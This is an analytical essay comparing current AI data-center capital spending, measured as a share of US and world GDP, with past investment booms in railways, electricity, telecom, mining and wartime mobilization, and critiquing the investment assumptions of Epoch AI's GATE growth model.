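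The annual figure understates how fast the companies are now spending. In the third quarter, the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they would spend $840 billion in a full year, or 2.7% of GDP, even without Oracle.

AI spending shows a few signs of strain. Guidance for 2026 rose by at least $80 billion between January and July but has hardly changed since. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, which is slight evidence that supply, as well as demand, limits the pace. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, so they will need more outside money to sustain this growth.

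Even so, Amazon and Alphabet told investors to expect much higher spending in 2027, and Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $985 billion. The agreement makes these figures somewhat more credible, but both are guesses.

### What the 2.5% includes and leaves out

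The biggest flaw in this share is that it divides worldwide spending by American GDP. Epoch AI uses 70% as a rough estimate of how much hyperscaler capex takes place in the United States. Counting only that portion lowers the 2026 share from 2.5% to about 1.8%.

The totals also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capex. If the five companies still spend $150 billion a year on things other than AI, as much as their entire capex in 2023, their AI spending in the United States would be about $450 billion in 2026, or 1.4% of GDP. This estimate is probably a little low, since some of the 2023 spending was already for AI.

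Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* avoids both problems by starting from US national statistics. It takes business spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, then adds data center construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. It puts investment in data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, so the boom had added about 0.7 percentage points by then. In the same quarter, the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent about $130 billion worldwide, equal to 1.7% of US GDP at an annual rate. US investment has almost certainly risen as a share of GDP since then, because the companies' quarterly spending grew by more than half between the first quarter and the third.

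Because of imports, anyone who uses the investment share to judge how much the boom strains the US economy will overestimate the strain. A server that an American company buys from Taiwan and installs in Virginia is American investment, so it belongs in the share. But foreign workers and factories produced it, so it displaces less American production than the same spending on tunnels or power lines would.

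Differences in how writers treat imports may also help explain why they disagree about how much AI has contributed to growth. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about one-fifth of growth over the year ending in that quarter. The different time periods probably explain part of the gap too. GDP figures also miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that this omission has lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points, which is far too small to change the shares here.

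Other omissions make the 2.5% too low. Wachter and Wachter leave out xAI and four smaller data center companies, CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, which together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Including them would raise the 2025 total by a tenth, to 1.4% of GDP. The hyperscalers also rent buildings that other investors pay for. Meta, for instance, is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished buildings.

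Accounting differences also make the timing less precise. Microsoft's and Oracle's figures through 2025 are for financial years that end in June and May, so they cover earlier months than calendar-year figures would, which matters when spending is growing quickly. Companies differ in whether they count certain leases as capex. Fitzgerald's tally implies that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion in 2024, while Wachter and Wachter's figures for them add up to $219 billion. The rise since 2024 is slightly smaller on Fitzgerald's basis, a factor of 2.9 instead of 3.2.

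These corrections affect the comparison less than they might seem to, because the older figures have similar faults. For example, most of the carriers' 1.15% in 2000 was ordinary spending on the existing telephone network.

### How 183 gigawatts becomes 3.63% of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh bases his projection on the data centers that companies have announced. He measures them by the electric power they will draw, in gigawatts (GW), and calculates the spending in four steps.

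A typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, made up of $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. That works out to $41 billion per gigawatt.

EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports a central case in which 182.8 GW of new US data center capacity opens from 2025 through 2032 and another 117.2 GW opens later. Companies never finish the remaining 226.9 GW, or 43% of the pipeline. In early 2026, the United States had about 50 GW of data centers and another 36 GW under construction.

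He then turns capacity into dollars. At the starting cost,

183 GW × $41 billion = $7.5 trillion

But he said in an October interview with Brookings that he assumes the cost per gigawatt rises by 4% a year. The journalist 许超 (Xu Chao) transcribed the interview in Chinese in *史上最大投资潮* ("The largest investment wave in history"). If companies opened the same amount of capacity each year, rising costs would bring the total to about $8.6 trillion. His figure is $10.3 trillion, so the other $1.7 trillion would go to early work on projects that open after 2032. This split is a rough reconstruction, because companies are unlikely to add capacity so evenly.

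The last step is to divide by GDP. Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.29 trillion a year, so an average of 3.63% of GDP implies an average GDP of about $35.5 trillion.

In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh simply multiplied 200 GW by $41 billion per GW to get $8.2 trillion, or just over $1 trillion a year. With GDP growing by 5% a year, that came to 2.8% of GDP. The September draft has less capacity opening by 2032 but adds rising costs and spending on projects that will open later, which account for most of the increase. Its assumption of slower GDP growth accounts for the rest. In the interview he said that 5% growth would lower the new average to about 3.5%, and that a strong productivity boom could lower it to about 3%.

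The projection is more sensitive to the cost of chips. When interviewers asked why costs should rise while computing keeps getting cheaper, Van Nieuwerburgh replied that he models power rather than calculations. He expects companies to respond to cheaper computing by doing more of it, so that the newest equipment still costs more per gigawatt each year. This is plausible given the record so far, but because equipment makes up two-thirds of the projected total, a fall in its cost per gigawatt would reduce that total.

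Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that the AI buildout would be larger relative to the economy than the major American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecom. He revised his averages for those booms between March and September. The railroad average fell from 2.4% of GDP to 2.24%, partly because he now starts it in 1870, while telecom rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. Electrification fell from 1.1% to about 0.5%, which matches Ulmer's data for 1905–1925. He acknowledges that the estimates were made on different bases and that the railroad figure omits locomotives and rolling stock.

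A projection of future AI spending differs in kind from a record of actual railroad spending, which includes slumps. His allowance for unfinished projects is sensible and close to the British experience of the 1840s, when companies left nearly half of the approved mileage unbuilt, though nobody knew that fraction in 1846.

To reach that average, spending would also have to keep rising for years. If we use the five companies' capex for the first two years, 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026, the remaining six years would have to average about 4.2%. That is above Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 and not far below the peak of American railroad spending in 1871. The comparison is loose because Van Nieuwerburgh counts every builder but only US sites, while the capex figures cover five companies worldwide. Those companies spend less in the US than they do worldwide, so the required rise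 is probably steeper.

### The booms side by side

The table gives the main measures for each boom and the period each average covers. The falls are in current prices, except for the American railroads, where they are adjusted for construction costs. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Boom | Peak share of GDP | Average share | Ramp rate (points a year) | Years from take-off to peak | Fall in spending |
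|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | 2.1% (1838) | – | 0.6 | 3 | 56% (1839–1843) |
| British railways, 1840s | 7.3% (1847) | 3.8% (1844–1851) | 2.1 | 3 | 78% (1847–1852) |
| US railroads, first postwar boom | about 5% (1871) | about 3% (1870–1877) | – | – | 75% (1871–1875) |
| US railroads, second postwar boom | about 4% (1881) | 2.4% (1870–1889) | about 1 | 3 | 65% (1881–1885) |
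| US electric utilities | 0.93% (1924) | 0.5% (1905–1925) | 0.15 | 5 | 18% (1924–1928), 84% by 1933 |
| US telecom carriers | 1.15% (2000) | 0.82% (1996–2003) | 0.12 | 4 | 52% (2000–2003) |
| AI, five hyperscalers | 2.5% so far (2026 forecast) | 1.3% (2023–2026) | 0.7 | 3 so far | none so far |
| AI, Van Nieuwerburgh's projection | – | 3.63% (2025–2032) | – | – | – |

AI spending has passed telecom's on peak share of GDP, average share and ramp rate. The five companies' share was already slightly above the carriers' peak in 2025 and is more than double it in 2026, and it has risen more than five times as fast. It is also well above Wachter and Wachter's figure of about 1.5% for the telecom peak and the broadest count of about 1.6%. The only higher figure is the 3.9% for all business spending on information technology in 2000.

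AI's lead over telecom is less certain if we count only AI-specific spending in the United States. That spending would be roughly 1.4% of GDP in 2026, only slightly above the carriers' peak. But the carriers' figure would need a similar correction, since their share of GDP rose by just 0.47 points during the boom. Comparing the increases in share is fairer, and AI's increase is larger on every measure, including Epoch AI's, which puts it at 0.7 points by early 2026.

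AI spending is still well below that of the British railway boom of the 1840s as a share of GDP. To match the railways' peak share in 2026, the five companies would have to spend $2.3 trillion, nearly three times what they plan. Even if their spending reaches 3.4% of GDP in 2027, four years after take-off, it will be less than half the peak that the railways reached in three years.

The yearly changes are closer than the averages suggest. The AI share is rising by about 1.3 points in 2026, almost the same as the railway share's 1.4-point rise in 1845. The railway share then rose faster, by 2.7 points in 1846 and 2.1 in 1847. The estimates for AI instead imply a slowdown, to an increase of about 0.9 points in 2027.

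AI also takes up a much smaller share of the country's investment than railways did. Railways grew from a sixth of British fixed investment in 1844 to half in 1847. The five hyperscalers' capex equals about 14% of American private fixed investment in 2026, which is less than the railways' share when their boom was just starting. The United States invests a far larger share of its income than Britain did in the 1840s, so AI companies have more construction crews and savings to draw on.

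So far, the AI boom looks most like the smaller British railway boom of the 1830s, when spending rose by 1.8 percentage points in three years to a peak of 2.1% of GDP. AI spending has risen by about 2 percentage points in the same time. If the estimates are right, the resemblance will end in 2027, because railway spending levelled off after the third year.

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection would put AI spending on a par with railway spending in the 1840s. AI spending would average 3.63% of GDP over eight years, compared with 3.8% for the railways from 1844 to 1851, a period that includes most of their collapse. AI spending would peak later and at a lower level.

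None of these shares is close to a tenth of world output, the level reached in some growth models. Because the companies' capex is worldwide, world output is the better denominator. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so $795 billion is about 0.7% of it. The capex would have to grow about fifteenfold relative to the world economy to reach a tenth.

### Growth since the start of each boom

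The investment company Vanguard charts how much each technology's share of GDP changed after its boom began, rather than the share itself. This avoids some of the problems with baselines, because ordinary spending on a network that was already large, such as the telephone system, isn't counted as part of the boom.

Vanguard dates the start of the AI boom to the third quarter of 2022 and uses data up to April 2026. The table shows approximate values read from Vanguard's chart and the average pace calculated from them.

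| Boom | Start | Rise in share of GDP (points) | Years taken | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2022 | 1.1 so far | 3–4 | 0.3 |
| Oil and gas | 1980 | just over 1.2 | 3–4 | 0.3 |
| US railroads | 1850 | 1.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Car manufacturing | 1946 | 1.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Telecom | 1995 | 1.2 | 5–6 | 0.2 |

By these readings, AI investment has risen faster than investment did in telecom and slightly faster than in railroads and cars, but no faster than in oil and gas. It has nearly matched the full rise of each of the four older booms and was still rising when the data ended. Vanguard notes that AI capex is running ahead of the forecast Vanguard made in December 2025.

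The chart makes AI spending look less exceptional relative to telecom than the companies' accounts do. One reason is that Vanguard's figure for the telecom boom, 1.2 points, is more than twice the rise in the carriers' capex, so it presumably includes computers or other equipment. Another is that Vanguard measures shares of price-adjusted GDP, which can exaggerate the growth of anything whose price is falling.

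Vanguard's choice of railroad boom matters even more. It uses American railroads in the 1850s, when the share rose by 1.3 points in five years. The share rose far more steeply in the American boom that began in 1878 and in the British boom of the 1840s. Vanguard's chart stops at about 1.2 points, a level the British line would have passed during 1845.

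## Are railways, electricity and telecom a sound guide to AI?

The earlier booms are a fairly good guide to how quickly AI spending can rise, and a weaker one to how high it can go. People who use them to predict a limit rely on two premises and a conclusion:

- AI resembles railways, electricity and telecom in the ways that matter for investment.
- Those booms show how much private investors will put into a new technology.
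- AI spending will therefore stay within their range, which tops out at about 7% of GDP in one year.

AI does resemble railways, electricity and telecom. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that in each case a technology with uses across the economy needed a large physical network, and builders had to raise the money before anyone knew how much demand there would be. Wachter and Wachter consider the American railroads the closest precedent, partly because the network survived its busts. It grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and shrank only after cars and highways took its traffic. But technologies that share these features can still attract very different amounts of investment, depending on how long the assets last and how much their owners can earn from them.

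### Few cases, and all of them large

Writers on AI usually pick these booms because they were large. Choosing by size is less of a problem for estimating a ceiling than it might seem, because a list of large booms should include the largest. But the usual list covers only new technologies, and other kinds of investment have reached higher levels.

Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) compared AI with booms in property, mining and oil in *Financing the AI boom*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They put the rise in American AI investment at about 1% of GDP. The increases in Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of the 2000s were both more than five times as large. The Japanese comparison is loose because its figure covers all business investment, while the Australian figure covers a single industry. Australian mining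 investment rose from 2% of GDP to 8%, according to *The Effect of the Mining Boom on the Australian Economy* (2014), a study from the country's central bank. That peak was slightly above the British railways' share in 1847. If the rise took the seven years from 2005 to 2012 that Aldasoro and colleagues give for the boom, mining's share grew by almost 0.9 percentage points a year.

Australian miners had an easier decision than AI companies do. The world price of Australia's mining exports more than tripled over the same decade, so miners could see much of the revenue before they built. The boom shows that private companies in a rich economy can build on this scale, but it is weaker evidence that investors will fund so much building based on a forecast.

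The small number of cases also limits the conclusions they can support. If nothing distinguished AI from the six earlier booms in railways, electricity and telecom, its peak share would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the seven, so it would have a one in seven chance of setting a record. Adding Australian mining makes that one in eight and raises the record to 8%. These odds are crude because the booms were not independent, but they are too high to justify saying that AI will stay within the range. They also can't be used to estimate how far a new record would exceed the old one.

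Selection distorts estimates of the bust more, because people remember the booms that ended badly. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* tested 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found share-price bubbles in 73% of them, so more than a quarter had none. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, compared dozens of technologies with and without bubbles and found that bubbles were more likely when a technology's prospects were uncertain, when it made a good story, when novices were investing, and when people could buy shares in companies that specialized in it. AI fits the first two conditions well but the last one less well, since most of the spending comes from companies with other large businesses. Both studies measure share prices, however, and neither shows how often spending collapsed.

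### What short-lived chips do to the comparison

Railroads and steelmakers wrote off track and mills over 40 to 45 years, according to an analysis in Fortune (2026), while hyperscalers write off AI hardware over five or six. How long the chips stay useful is disputed. The National Law Review reports that the investor Michael Burry estimates two to three years, while the chip designer Nvidia says its customers assume four to six. The technology site SiliconANGLE expects about five, because chips too old for the most demanding training can still do other work. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

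Wachter and Wachter use a four-year life, which means a depreciation rate of 25% a year, compared with about 7% for the rest of the country's capital. At those rates, the five hyperscalers accounted for 3.3% of American private investment in 2022 but only 0.9% of the capital stock. They also try a lower rate, since about a third of the cost of a data center goes to buildings and power equipment that last much longer:

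(1/3 × 5%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 15%

Suppose that three industries each spend 3% of GDP a year, starting with no assets, in an economy that isn't growing. Their gross shares are equal. Each industry's net share, the part that adds to its capital stock, is

net share in year *n* = 3% × (1 − δ)^(*n* − 1)

where δ is the depreciation rate. The table uses Ulmer's rate of 1.54% for railroads and the two rates for AI.

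| Year | Railroad (1.54%) | Data centers (15%) | Chips alone (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

After ten years, the railroad is worth 28% of GDP and still growing, while the chips are worth 11% and their owners spend nearly all their money replacing old ones.

A ceiling taken from the railways could apply to AI's gross or net spending, depending on what stopped the railways from spending more. If they ran short of savings or workers, the ceiling should apply to the gross share, because replacing a chip takes as much money and labor as adding one. If they had all the track they could use, it should apply to the net share, and AI's gross share could go higher and stay there. At the 25% depreciation rate, maintaining a stock of chips worth 20% of GDP takes 5% of GDP a year, while track of the same value needs only 0.3%.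 Replacing a large stock of chips could therefore keep AI spending at the American railroad peak of 1871 every year, without any mania.

Net spending also understates how much computing power companies gain, because replacing old chips adds capacity, whereas replacing worn-out railroad track mostly restored existing capacity. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. At that rate, a company that replaces a four-year-old chip with one of the same price gets about 2.9 times the computing power (1.3⁴).

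Asset life has made little difference so far because most AI hardware is new. At a 25% depreciation rate, the five hyperscalers need about $225 billion in 2026 to replace depreciated assets. That leaves about $570 billion for expansion, or 1.8% of GDP, compared with 2.5% for their total spending. The 15% rate gives almost the same result, 1.9%, because it implies that the companies started the boom with a larger stock of assets. Replacement takes a little over a quarter of their capital spending, compared with a third for American railroads in the 1870s and 1880s.

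### Is automating work worth more than a railway?

Investors may have stopped at spending 7% of GDP in 1847 because railways weren't worth more than that. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, argue that AI could be worth far more. Employers worldwide pay about $50 trillion a year for labor. If AI could do all of that work, reaching that point even slightly sooner would justify enormous spending. In Epoch AI's GATE model, a planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output.

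This is a serious objection to any ceiling based on railways. But investors count only the gains they expect to collect, not every gain to society as a planner would. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI investors require a 15% return. With another 25% for depreciation, each dollar of compute has to earn 40 cents a year. If investors collected the whole $50 trillion, they could justify owning $125 trillion of compute. Replacing a quarter of it each year would cost $31 trillion, more than a quarter of world output. If they collected 5%, they could justify only $6.25 trillion of compute, and replacement would take about 1.4% of world output.

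To sustain spending at a tenth of world output, compute owners would have to collect more than a third of what employers now pay for labor. This calculation leaves out electricity and staff, which would raise the required amount, and economic growth, which could lower it. Spending could also be higher for some years while companies build up their stock of compute.

Even current plans require a noticeable shift in income. The asset manager PIMCO considers a case in which the AI industry takes in $1.2 trillion a year. If all of that came from savings on labor, labor's share of American national income would have to fall by four percentage points. At 40 cents of annual revenue per dollar of compute, $1.2 trillion would support $3 trillion of compute. Wachter and Wachter's spending estimates imply that the five hyperscalers will own about $2.2 trillion of compute by the end of 2027.

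### Who captures the gains

The owners of earlier networks kept only a small part of the benefits. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, gives three reasons. Railroads charged by weight and distance, so an Iowa farmer who earned more by shipping grain to Chicago kept the extra income. Railroads also couldn't see which farms were most profitable, and they lacked the skills to run a farm. Electric utilities were in much the same position. A factory paid a regulated rate for each kilowatt-hour, whether it was making an innovative product or an ordinary one. Telecom carriers charged a successful internet startup the same rates as any other customer.

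Kshirsagar thinks AI companies may escape all three limits. They charge for each use of a model, and no regulator caps the price. They can see from usage which of their customers' products are succeeding, and several already sell software that competes with those products. A company that builds on an AI model also relies on it for much of what its product does, whereas one that ran its website on Amazon's servers in the 2010s still wrote its own software. If he is right, AI companies could keep a larger share of the gains than railroads did, and could justify spending more.

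His history emphasizes regulation, but regulation came late. By his own account, the American law of 1887 took nearly two decades to become effective, so it can't explain why so many railroads failed to pay their bondholders in the 1870s. British shareholders in the 1840s lost money because lines cost too much and competed for the same traffic. Competition among builders probably did more than regulation to pass the gains on to customers, and AI companies also face plenty of competition, with the five hyperscalers building for overlapping markets. Kshirsagar also notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could hold down what the owners charge.

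A large gap between a technology's value to society and its owners' profits would be normal. The economist Randall Morck (2021) writes that corporate research benefits society several times as much as it benefits the companies that fund it. EconoFact calls one possible end to the AI boom a "profitability bust", in which the economic gains are real but investors can't turn them into enough profit.

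Weak profits would not necessarily keep spending low while the boom lasted, because spending during a boom is limited by the profits investors expect, which can be far from what they eventually get. Wachter and Wachter point out that when companies expect the winner to take most of a market, each may invest as if it will be the winner, and together they build more than the market can profitably support. British railway promoters did something similar when several of them counted the same coach passengers as future customers.

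Potlogea and Ho tested part of this objection in the GATE model. First-year investment barely changed when they assumed that developers capture less of the value of their research. When they also added uncertainty about how much work AI could automate, first-year investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. Hyperscalers' spending in 2026 is about 0.7% of world output. Potlogea and Ho say that they can't identify the main reason for the gap and that investors may see something the model leaves out. They also acknowledge that the model omits market power and imperfect competition, which determine who collects the gains.

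This argument shows that no economic law limits AI investment to the scale of the railway boom. But when an economic model's answer is more than 20 times what well-informed companies are spending, the model is more likely to be wrong than the companies are.

### Richer economies and fewer funders

A rich country can devote more of its income to an investment boom than Britain could in the 1840s, when most families had little to spare. At their peak, railways took half of British fixed investment. American private fixed investment is about 17.5% of GDP, so AI spending could reach almost 9% of GDP before it took as large a share. But wealth alone doesn't give a country a reason to spend that much. The United States was much richer in 1924 and 2000 than Britain was in 1847, yet investment by electric utilities and by telecom carriers each peaked at around 1% of GDP.

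The people making the investment decisions have also changed. Thousands of individuals bought British railway shares, and the new telecom carriers depended on the bond market. Five companies now make most of the decisions about AI spending, and until recently they could fund it from their own profits. This lets them move faster than a railway promoter who had to find shareholders first.

That advantage is running out. The five companies will spend about 90% of their operating cash flow on data centers in 2026, up from a historical average of 40%, according to Tunguz. If so, their spending of about $795 billion implies operating cash flow of roughly $880 billion, or 2.8% of GDP. Unless their profits grow, outside investors will have to fund any spending above that amount, as they funded most of the spending in the railway booms.

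Outside investors have so far been willing to fund AI spending. Tunguz expects the companies to issue $159 billion in bonds in 2026, compared with an average of $20 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a $30 billion Meta data center for which investors lent $27 billion, at an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have more than $200 billion in loans to AI-related companies. The funds charge these companies about the same as other borrowers, so they see AI as an ordinary risk. Share prices, however, imply extraordinary profits, and lenders and shareholders can hardly both be right. If lenders changed their minds, it would matter more with AI spending at 4% of GDP than at 2%.

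### A national boom and a worldwide one

A country can spend heavily on an investment boom by importing much of what it needs. About half of the value of Australia's resource projects came from imports, according to Engineering News' *Investment in Aus resources sector to rise to 8% of GDP*. Australian workers and factories therefore supplied work and goods worth only about 4% of GDP at the peak. American companies are doing the same by buying servers from Asia.

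The world as a whole cannot import equipment from elsewhere. If all large economies tried to build data centers at once, they would compete for the same chips and turbines, so a national peak of 7% or 8% is an optimistic guide to what the whole world could manage.

If the United States alone paid for a boom that took a tenth of world output, it would spend about 37% of its GDP. The country has devoted that much to a single purpose only once, in the Second World War.

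### War as a higher ceiling

National defense took more than 40% of American GDP in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). Tunguz puts spending on the First World War at 12.3% of GDP in 1918. An economy can redirect far more of its output than any railway boom did, so the limit in the historical record depends on whether the state is paying.

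The government got this money and labor largely by compulsion. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from 3.9 million to 42.6 million after a 1942 law, and taxes covered half the cost of the war, according to Macmillan's *Financing the War*. The government borrowed the rest. Lumen Learning's *The Wartime Economy* describes how car and appliance makers switched to making weapons, housebuilding stopped, and families needed ration cards for gasoline, meat and sugar. The top income tax rate reached 94%. Officials also controlled prices, and by 1945 the government owned billions of dollars' worth of factories, according to *Financing, World War II*.

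The economy also grew very quickly. Government investment raised the country's productive capacity by as much as 50%, according to an estimate in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Millions of people were still out of work when the buildup began, so much of the extra output came from workers and machines that had been idle.

Little of this currently applies to AI. Much of the wartime money went to soldiers' pay and ammunition, so the 40% is not an investment share. Data centers also have to earn a return, which nobody expected of tanks. And the car factories that could switch to making tanks can't switch to making advanced chips.

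The US government has spent much less on technology projects than on wars. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP at its peak and the Apollo program at 0.8%. The five hyperscalers already spend about three times Apollo's share of GDP. Government money for the industry is still small by comparison. In *Financed Like Utilities*, the newsletter writer vedanjanam describes how the government converted $8.9 billion in unpaid grants into a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The $8.9 billion is about 1% of what the hyperscalers will spend in 2026.

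This could change. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Berg and Ho note that the Defense Production Act would let the government give such a project priority for power equipment. A forecast that AI spending will reach a tenth of world output is more plausible if governments come to see AI as a matter of national survival. Forecasters who rely on that assumption should say so, because their forecast then depends on politics as much as on returns on compute.

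### Which measures carry over

The ramp rate is the part of past booms that best carries over to AI. It depends mainly on how fast companies can get permits, hire crews and expand their suppliers, and much less on the technology's eventual value. The short life of chips barely distorts it, because companies have little to replace in the first few years. The ramp rates of the fastest private booms were also broadly similar, at about 0.9 points of GDP a year for Australian mining, 1 for American railroads after 1878 and 2.1 for British railways in the 1840s. Electric utilities and telecom carriers were much slower, but probably because they expected to gain less from building faster, so their pace is a poor estimate of the maximum.

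The peak share of GDP in past booms is a less reliable guide to AI, because AI's peak depends on how much its owners expect to earn and on whether governments pay. Anyone forecasting a peak above 8% of one country's GDP needs a specific reason why AI is different. One possible reason is that it could automate most work. The number of years from take-off to peak is also hard to apply to AI. Britain's three-year rise in railway investment followed a parliamentary timetable that has no equivalent today.

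Past booms are least useful for predicting how far AI spending might fall and how long it might stay low. Railways could cut spending by three-quarters and keep running trains on their existing track, and some took more than a decade to spend as much again. An AI company that stops buying chips loses most of its capacity within a few years, so it has to resume spending much sooner or accept a smaller business.

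## How fast can AI investment rise in growth models once historical limits are imposed?

If AI investment grew at the pace of British railway investment in the 1840s, it would rise from 2.5% to 10% of US GDP in about four years and reach 24% after about ten. In GATE, Epoch AI's growth model, the planner invests 24% of world output in AI in the first year. GATE has a strong constraint on fast investment, but Epoch AI based it on how long chip factories take to build, not on earlier booms.

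### How GATE slows investment down

The GATE planner divides spending among consumption, ordinary investment, compute, and research on better chips and software. It also decides how much of the existing compute should train new AI systems and how much should run them. Training extends the range of tasks that AI can do, and running the systems supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. According to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's technical paper on the model, a program searches for the plan that makes a typical household best off over about 160 years, with each year's benefit counting 5% less than the previous year's. By default, the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

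For ordinary capital, such as factories, GATE uses the standard adjustment cost:

spending = *I* + *aI*²/(2*K*)

Here *I* is effective investment, meaning the value of the capital actually installed, *K* is the existing capital stock, and *a* is a time in years. GATE sets *a* to one year. At that value, someone who owns $100 million of factories has to spend $62.5 million to add another $50 million of factories in a year.

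The formula for compute is much steeper. With everything in dollars, it is

spending = *K*/(4*a*) × [(1 + *aI*/*K*)⁴ − 1]

and *a* is two years. If both 4s were 2s, this would be the formula for ordinary capital. The table shows what the two formulas imply for the average cost of each dollar's worth of new equipment.

| Amount added in a year, as a share of the stock | Ordinary capital | Compute |
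|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10.00 |
| 200% | $2.00 | $39.00 |

Epoch AI's documentation overstates how much adjustment costs limit the growth of ordinary capital. In its example, someone spends as much in a year as the whole existing stock is worth and loses around 70% of that money to adjustment costs. Under the formula, the loss is only about 27%, and the other 73% becomes capital.

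The two-year timescale for compute comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 is Epoch AI's judgment. It assumed that the chip supply chain is harder to expand than ordinary industry because it relies on specialized machines and chemicals, so it chose an exponent well above the usual 2. An outside review that Epoch AI published describes the assumptions about adjustment costs as controversial and in need of a better explanation.

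Oddly, even keeping the amount of compute constant is expensive in GATE. The model assumes that 30% of compute wears out each year, based on the failure rate of graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Replacing that 30% costs $2.31 for each dollar's worth. But GATE values compute at the market price of Nvidia's H100 chip, about $40,000, which companies were paying while they expanded quickly. The formula therefore adds a cost for investing quickly to a price that probably already included one.

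### Were railways this expensive to build in a hurry?

British railways allow a rough test of these formulas. Companies had about £71 million invested in open lines at the start of 1846, and they spent £30 million that year, or 42% of the stock. Investing that quickly should have raised their costs by 18% under GATE's formula for ordinary capital and by 89% under its formula for compute.

If haste caused all of the 50% cost overrun of the 1840s, the right value of *a* in the ordinary formula would be about 3.6 years, somewhat above the one to three years that *GATE* cites from a study of the British economy between 1970 and 2000. The effect of haste was probably much smaller, since costs overran by even more in the slower boom of the 1830s.

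The railway record therefore gives no reason to think that GATE's limit on how fast compute can grow is too loose. If anything, the limit is too strict, although advanced chips may be harder to produce quickly than railway embankments, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and thousands of contractors could dig.

A modeler could check the same formula against AI hardware prices. At Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate of 25%, the five hyperscalers owned about $615 billion of compute at the start of 2024 and $900 billion at the start of 2026. Their annual spending grew faster, from $226 billion to about $795 billion. GATE's formula implies that, apart from any change in technology, the average cost of a given amount of hardware should have risen by more than 40% between 2024 and 2026. If the prices of servers and their components, adjusted for performance, have risen much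 less, the exponent of 4 is too high.

### What $25 trillion would buy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, reported that even with this brake, the default settings led the planner to put 20% of world output into AI immediately, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called this unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho reported $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output.

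The five hyperscalers spent $381 billion that year, so the model's figure is about 66 times too high. It also implies a jump of nearly 24 percentage points in one year. In Britain alone, investment rose by 2.7 points in the fastest year of the railway boom.

Under GATE's cost formula, most of the predicted $25 trillion would cover the extra cost of installing compute quickly. Assuming the same 25% depreciation rate, the hyperscalers owned about $690 billion of compute at the start of 2025. If the planner started from that stock and spent the whole $25 trillion on hardware, it would install only about $1.1 trillion worth, and the last dollar's worth would cost about $70. These figures are rough, because other companies own compute too and some of the $25 trillion would go to research. The planner pays the extra cost because having compute one year sooner is worth so much in the model.

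A stronger brake would not bring the model's spending close to actual spending. For a given value of compute, spending in this formula is inversely proportional to *a*. Raising *a* from two years to four, the top of Epoch AI's range, would cut the planner's spending by about half, to 12% of world output. Matching the hyperscalers' actual spending would require an *a* of about 130 years, and even that is an underestimate, because lower spending would make compute scarcer and therefore more valuable. The main problem must be that the model values compute too highly.

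### Why the planner values compute so highly

In GATE, AI speeds up economic growth long before it can do every job. Potlogea and Ho found that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of that happening at around one in a thousand in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast.

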